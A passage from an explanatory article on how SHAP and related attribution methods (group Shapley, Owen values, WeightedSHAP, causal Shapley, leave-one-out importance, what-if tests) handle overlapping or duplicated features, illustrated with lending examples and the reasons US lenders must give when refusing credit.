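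None of the experiments that compared scores with rules varied the correlation between features, though some of their data contained overlapping features. In the adult income data, for example, someone recorded as a husband is almost always recorded as married and male. The nine-condition anchor that Ribeiro and colleagues give for a borderline case includes all three facts. Redundant conditions can therefore make a rule longer, just as redundant features can add bars to a SHAP chart. But the researchers didn't measure whether this overlap affected people's answers.

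A direct test would use the earlier lender example. One group would see SHAP scores for a model with income in a single column, and another would see scores for the equivalent model with income in five columns. Both groups would say whether income or the other feature mattered more. Other groups could answer the same question using anchors. Without such an experiment, it remains unknown how often credit sharing misleads people in practice and whether rules would help them.

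## Which methods can show what matters most when features overlap?

Several methods can show that income matters most when a lender's database stores it in five identical columns, but they define importance differently. Some measure income's share of a prediction, while others measure what happens when the model loses access to income data or when an applicant's income changes. In the earlier example, SHAP ranked an independent feature first because the model gave it a weight of 4 and each income column a weight of 2.

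### Scoring a group as one feature

The most direct remedy is to treat the five income columns as one player in the Shapley calculation, so they always enter together. Income then adds 10 points to the expected prediction whether it enters before or after the other feature, and the other feature adds 4, so income ranks first.

With $g$ groups, the score of a group $G$ is

$$\phi_G = \sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\big[v(T\cup G)-v(T)\big]$$

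where $T$ runs over all sets of other groups, $|T|$ counts the groups in the set, and $v(T)$ is the expected prediction when one knows every feature in them. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend this method for models with many features, because strong dependence spreads a joint contribution over many small scores. It also saves computation. Sorting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion.

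A shortcut is to add up the ordinary SHAP values within each group. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* does this for clusters of correlated features, and notes that features may reach a top-ten list as a group even if each misses it separately. Jullum and colleagues prove that the sum equals the group's own score if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. The income example meets both conditions, but the earlier 50-point deduction for a high income with a short history does not, because it depends on income and history together. Storing income twice changed its combined share of that deduction from −24 to −18.7, and scoring the two columns as one group restores −24.

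Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give an example in which the sum of the SHAP values for late payments depends on how a lender counts them. One version of the data has separate columns for payments under and over three months late. The other has columns for all late payments and for those over three months late. For a borrower with 40 payments over three months late and none under, the late-payment columns' SHAP values add up to about 1/2 in the first version and about 2/3 in the second, although the model's output is the same. The group score is about 1/2 in both.

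Grouping can also remove the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP. When the model puts all its income weight on one column, the two versions score the individual columns differently, but both give the group a score of 10 because income is independent of the other feature. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes earlier work that used grouping to unify the two versions and make marginal scores more stable. The income group's score also stays at 10 if retraining moves the weight to another income column, so grouping avoids the spreading that averaging over retrained models caused.

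### Dividing a group's score among its members

A group score doesn't show which column the model uses. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, divides the group's score among its members. It averages each member's contribution over only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. In the income example, each of the five columns gets 2, so a chart could show one bar of 10 divided into five pieces.

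The Owen value keeps the efficiency axiom, and *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that it equals the Shapley value when every group has one member. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dimensions of Power* that the Owen value gives up symmetry because two features that play the same role can belong to different groups.

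For example, SHAP gave each condition 0.234 for the lender who requires four equally common conditions. If an analyst groups three of them and leaves the fourth alone, the group scores 0.656 and the fourth condition 0.281. The Owen value then gives each grouped condition 0.219. The fourth condition now ranks first, although all four have the same role in the model.

### Choosing the groups

The way features are grouped can change what ranks first. In the earlier model with one strong feature worth 5 points and forty weak ones worth 0.5 each, the weak features rank first as a single group, with 20 points. If they are split into eight groups of five, each group scores 2.5 points and the strong feature ranks first.

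Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a new game. They advise treating features as one unit only when people would naturally interpret or remove them together. In their fraud example, a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and VPN use all describe a suspicious login. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by type or by statistical dependence, but say there is "no gold standard" and that trying several groupings may help.

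Chen, Chen and Ye use the Give Me Some Credit data to show that grouping features can change which ranks first. One borrower owed 101% of their credit limits and had made nine late payments, which the dataset divides among three columns by how late they were. The ratio of debt to credit limits had the highest score of any single feature, but late payments ranked first as a group. Grouping the three columns is sensible because they record the same kind of behaviour, but a group can also rank higher simply because it contains more features.

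The researchers then moved one of the late payments from the 30-day column to the 60-day column. The combined SHAP value of the three columns fell even though the borrower's record had become worse. The group's total under the Owen value did not fall.

### Larger units in images and text

A single pixel or word often means little, so researchers have tried larger units. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides an image into connected shapes and calculates a Shapley value for each. It labels each shape with one of eight sizes and a type, such as circle, rectangle or elongated. An explanation can then show that a large elongated shape supported the prediction and a small circle counted against it. The paper tests the method on five image datasets with three kinds of neural network. The method outperformed competing methods on several benchmarks, and participants in a user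 study preferred its explanations to standard ones.

However, small shapes may lie inside larger ones. MorphoSHAP hides a missing shape by painting it grey, but a pixel stays visible if any shape containing it is present. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its eye, and the eye lies inside both a small circle and a larger oval. Either shape alone reveals the eye, so the two share the credit equally, like duplicate columns. Larger units therefore prevent credit sharing only if they don't overlap.

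*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose which parts of a text to score. In one example, a language model advised a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show which facts in them had mattered. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" and recalculated the scores. Fidelity, measured by how the answer changes as the highest-scoring text is removed or added, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

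Boyle and colleagues asked ten people to create explanations this way, then asked four experts to compare them with explanations from two automatic methods. The experts preferred the user-made explanations in 64% of comparisons. This is weak evidence because there were only four judges, and it measures preference rather than understanding. Users might also choose units that confirm what they already believe, so the tool displays the fidelity score.

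### Retraining without a feature

Leave-one-out importance tells a developer how much accuracy would be lost without a feature. The developer drops a feature or group $S$, retrains the model and measures the increase in average squared error:

$$\psi(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu_{-S}(X))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\mu$ is the best possible prediction from all the features, and $\mu_{-S}$ is the best prediction without $S$. Suppose the lender's formula gives the expected outcome, and income and the other feature each have variance 1. The losses are:

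| Dropped from the data | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| Any one income column | 0 |
| Any four income columns | 0 |
| All five income columns | 100 |
| The other feature | 16 |

The zeros are correct because a retrained model can get the same information from any remaining income column. The 100 is also correct because removing all five columns leaves the model with no information about income. A developer can safely delete one column with an importance of zero, but deleting all of them at once would remove income entirely, so the developer needs to recalculate the importance of the remaining columns after each deletion.

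Leave-one-out importance falls more gradually when features are correlated than when they are exact copies. In a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is $r$, a feature with coefficient $\beta$ has an importance of $\beta^2(1-r^2)$. A coefficient of 3 gives 9 when the features are independent and 1.71 when their correlation is 0.9. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, here 0.19, which gives 9 again. For exact copies, this correction divides zero by zero, so the developer still has to group them.

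The method requires retraining the model for every feature or group tested. It also measures how useful that feature or group is to a newly trained model, so it can't explain a decision by the model already in use. A deployed model might put all its weight for income on the column the developer found dispensable.

### Weighting some arrivals more than others

*WeightedSHAP* proposes another way to choose the top feature. It calls a feature more influential if knowing only that feature gives a more accurate estimate of the prediction. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the model is $f = 1.5x_1 + x_2$. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -2$, the prediction is −0.5. Someone who knows only $x_1$ would expect 2.1, and someone who knows only $x_2$ would expect −3.8, so $x_1$ gives the better estimate. But the conditional SHAP values are 2.7 for $x_1$ and −3.2 for $x_2$, which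 puts $x_2$ first.

The paper works through four such cases, combining two linear models with correlations of 0.2 and 0.6. In all four, SHAP picks the less influential feature for some inputs, and the region where this happens is larger at the higher correlation. For the model above, that region covers about 2.5% of Gaussian cases at a correlation of 0.2 and 9% at 0.6. These examples prove that the error can occur, but not that it grows with correlation in every model.

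The paper's remedy, also called WeightedSHAP, changes how much each stage of arrival counts. Let $\Delta_j(x_i)$ be the average contribution of feature $i$ when it arrives in position $j$ out of $d$. SHAP gives every position the same weight, $1/d$, and WeightedSHAP allows other weights:

$$\phi_w(x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\Delta_j(x_i),\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

WeightedSHAP lets the user choose a measure of quality, then selects the weights that do best on it. In the paper's experiments, the measure adds features in order of their scores and sums the error in the estimated prediction after each step. In a simulation with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6, the total error was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP and 1.65 for SHAP. WeightedSHAP was almost certain to do at least as well as SHAP, because the software chose its weights to reduce this same error and SHAP's equal weights were among the options.

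For the five income columns, the result depends on the weight given to each position in the order. Under conditional SHAP, an income column contributes 10 points on average if it is added first, 2 if it is added second, and nothing after that. The other feature always contributes 4. Putting all the weight on the first position gives each income column 10 and ranks them all above the other feature, while putting it all on the last position gives them zero.

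The paper's error measure would not favour ranking the five income columns first. With that ranking, the estimate is 4 points too low for five steps, until the other feature is added sixth, so the total error is 20. If the other feature is ranked first, the estimate is 10 points too low after one step and exact after two, so the total error is 10. The measure favours rankings that combine different kinds of information early, and these may not put the most important quantity first.

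WeightedSHAP drops the efficiency axiom, so its scores no longer have to add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. The paper argues that this matters little for ranking features. It matters more to someone who wants to divide a particular prediction exactly among the features.

### Using knowledge of causes

Causal and asymmetric Shapley values use knowledge of which features influence which. The asymmetric version changes only the orders of arrival, putting causes before their effects. The causal version, which Heskes and colleagues proposed, keeps every order but changes the value function:

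$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

The *do* means that someone sets the features in $S$ to these values in the real world. The change affects any features they cause, but not the features that caused them.

The earlier Gaussian example shows the difference. The model uses only feature 1, the correlation is 0.9, and both features equal 1. Each pair of numbers gives the scores of features 1 and 2:

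| How the features are related | Conditional SHAP | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| An outside factor causes both | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |

Marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0 in every row. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that using it is equivalent to assuming no causal links among the features.

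Asymmetric and causal Shapley values can both rank income first if one income column is the original and the other four are copied from it. Asymmetric Shapley values then give the original all 10 points. Causal Shapley values give it 6 and each copy 1, because changing a copy doesn't change the original. The other feature scores 4, so the original ranks above it in both cases. Neither method helps if all five columns come from the same payslip and none is copied from another.

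Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom, while causal Shapley values keep all four axioms for their own value function but require more causal knowledge. The analyst has to know whether two features are correlated because one affects the other or because something else affects both. Data on the features alone usually can't show which is true.

### Adjusting for correlation

Some newer methods aim to correct SHAP for correlation, but the correction can spread credit further. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates conditional Shapley values by treating the features as jointly Gaussian. Its software samples groups of weakly correlated features more often, then reweights the results to remove the resulting bias. With enough samples, the method satisfies all the Shapley axioms.

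By default, the software replaces unknown features with their expected values instead of averaging the predictions over many possible values. The two approaches are equivalent for a linear model but can differ for boosted trees, which El Hamdi and colleagues used in their tests. When they differ, the scores satisfy the axioms for a slightly different value function from the one the paper sets out to estimate.

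In one test, four of ten features were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.99, and only the first determined the outcome. Corr-SHAP divided the importance among all four, while the other methods concentrated it on one or two. El Hamdi and colleagues regard the concentration as a failure because all four features carry the same information. But someone looking for the feature that determined the outcome would prefer the concentrated result. Corr-SHAP would also give each of the five income columns a score of about 2, so the other feature would rank first.

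Verdinelli and Wasserman remove the effect of correlation differently, by asking what a feature's leave-one-out importance would be if it were independent of the others. For a linear outcome, this is the squared coefficient, regardless of the correlations. The importance scores no longer have to add up, and estimating them requires predictions for combinations of values that may rarely occur in the data. The method also doesn't help with duplicates. If the lender's weights are the true coefficients, each income column has an importance of 4 and the other feature has 16.

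*Explaining the Unexplained* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) separates each Shapley value into an independent contribution and an interaction contribution. Its motivating example is a decision tree whose first split uses a feature that SHAP ranks only second. That ranking may be correct, because the first split in a tree need not be the one that changes the prediction most. Even so, separating the contributions could help a reader see why a feature's score is small.

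### Changing the inputs directly

A what-if test changes one feature or a whole group and reruns the model to see how the prediction changes, which is often what a refused applicant wants to know. In the income example, setting one income column to its average lowers the prediction by 2 points. Setting all five to their averages lowers it by 10, and setting the other feature to its average lowers it by 4.

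The single-column test creates an applicant whose income is average in one column and high in the other four, which could happen only through a data error. This test can help an engineer check how the model uses each column, but an applicant needs the group test, which changes all five columns together, as a real change in income would.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss conditions that substitute for each other. The earlier lender accepts either of two conditions, so if an applicant meets both, changing just one wouldn't alter the decision, and neither would seem to matter. The tests therefore also have to change both conditions together.

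Naudot and colleagues compare counterfactual ("what-if") scores with Shapley values and several related measures. Only the counterfactual score is guaranteed to have the same sign as the effect of removing the feature from the full set. It does not satisfy efficiency, so the effects of separate changes need not add up to the effect of making them together.

A single test needs only one or a few runs of the model and no retraining. But the number of possible feature groups doubles with each added feature, and the result depends on the size of the change. Raising income by $1,000 may have no effect even if raising it by $10,000 would reverse the decision. The test also measures only the model's behavior, so it can't show that raising someone's income would make them more likely to repay.

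### Stating the reasons for refusing credit

American lenders face a version of this problem whenever they refuse an application. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give specific reasons or tell applicants that they have the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. According to *Interp 9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, a lender must disclose the principal reasons but doesn't have to give a specific number, and giving more than four is unlikely to be helpful.

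A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", according to the commentary quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade body America's Credit Unions.

Suppose the lender with five income columns uses length of credit history as its other feature. Income and history are each either high (+1) or low (−1), with all four combinations equally common. The lender refuses anyone whose score is below the average of zero. An applicant with a low income and a short history scores −14. Three kinds of explanation would fill in the notice differently:

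| Explanation | First reason | Other reasons, up to four in total |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values for columns | Length of credit history (−4) | Three of the five income columns (−2 each) |
| SHAP values for groups | Income (−10) | Length of credit history (−4) |
| Rule that keeps the columns linked | Income | None |

The notice based on column scores is the worst. It lists credit history first and then income three times, perhaps under different names. Yet the applicant would still be refused, with a score of −6, if they had a longer history and the same low income, but would get the loan, with a score of +6, if they had a high income and the same short history.

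The group scores and the rule both put income first. The rule needs only one income column, since every applicant with a low income is refused. If the software treats the columns as independent, the rule needs four of them to guarantee refusal. A lender who copied that rule into the notice would then state the same reason four times.

A rule can also leave out a principal reason. Suppose another lender requires both a high income and a long history, and an applicant has neither. Either shortcoming guarantees refusal, so an anchor would include only one. An applicant told only about income could raise it, apply again and be refused for a short history. If half of all applicants meet each condition, SHAP gives both shortcomings −0.125, and the notice would list both. For this lender, the SHAP scores are more useful to the applicant than the shortest rule.
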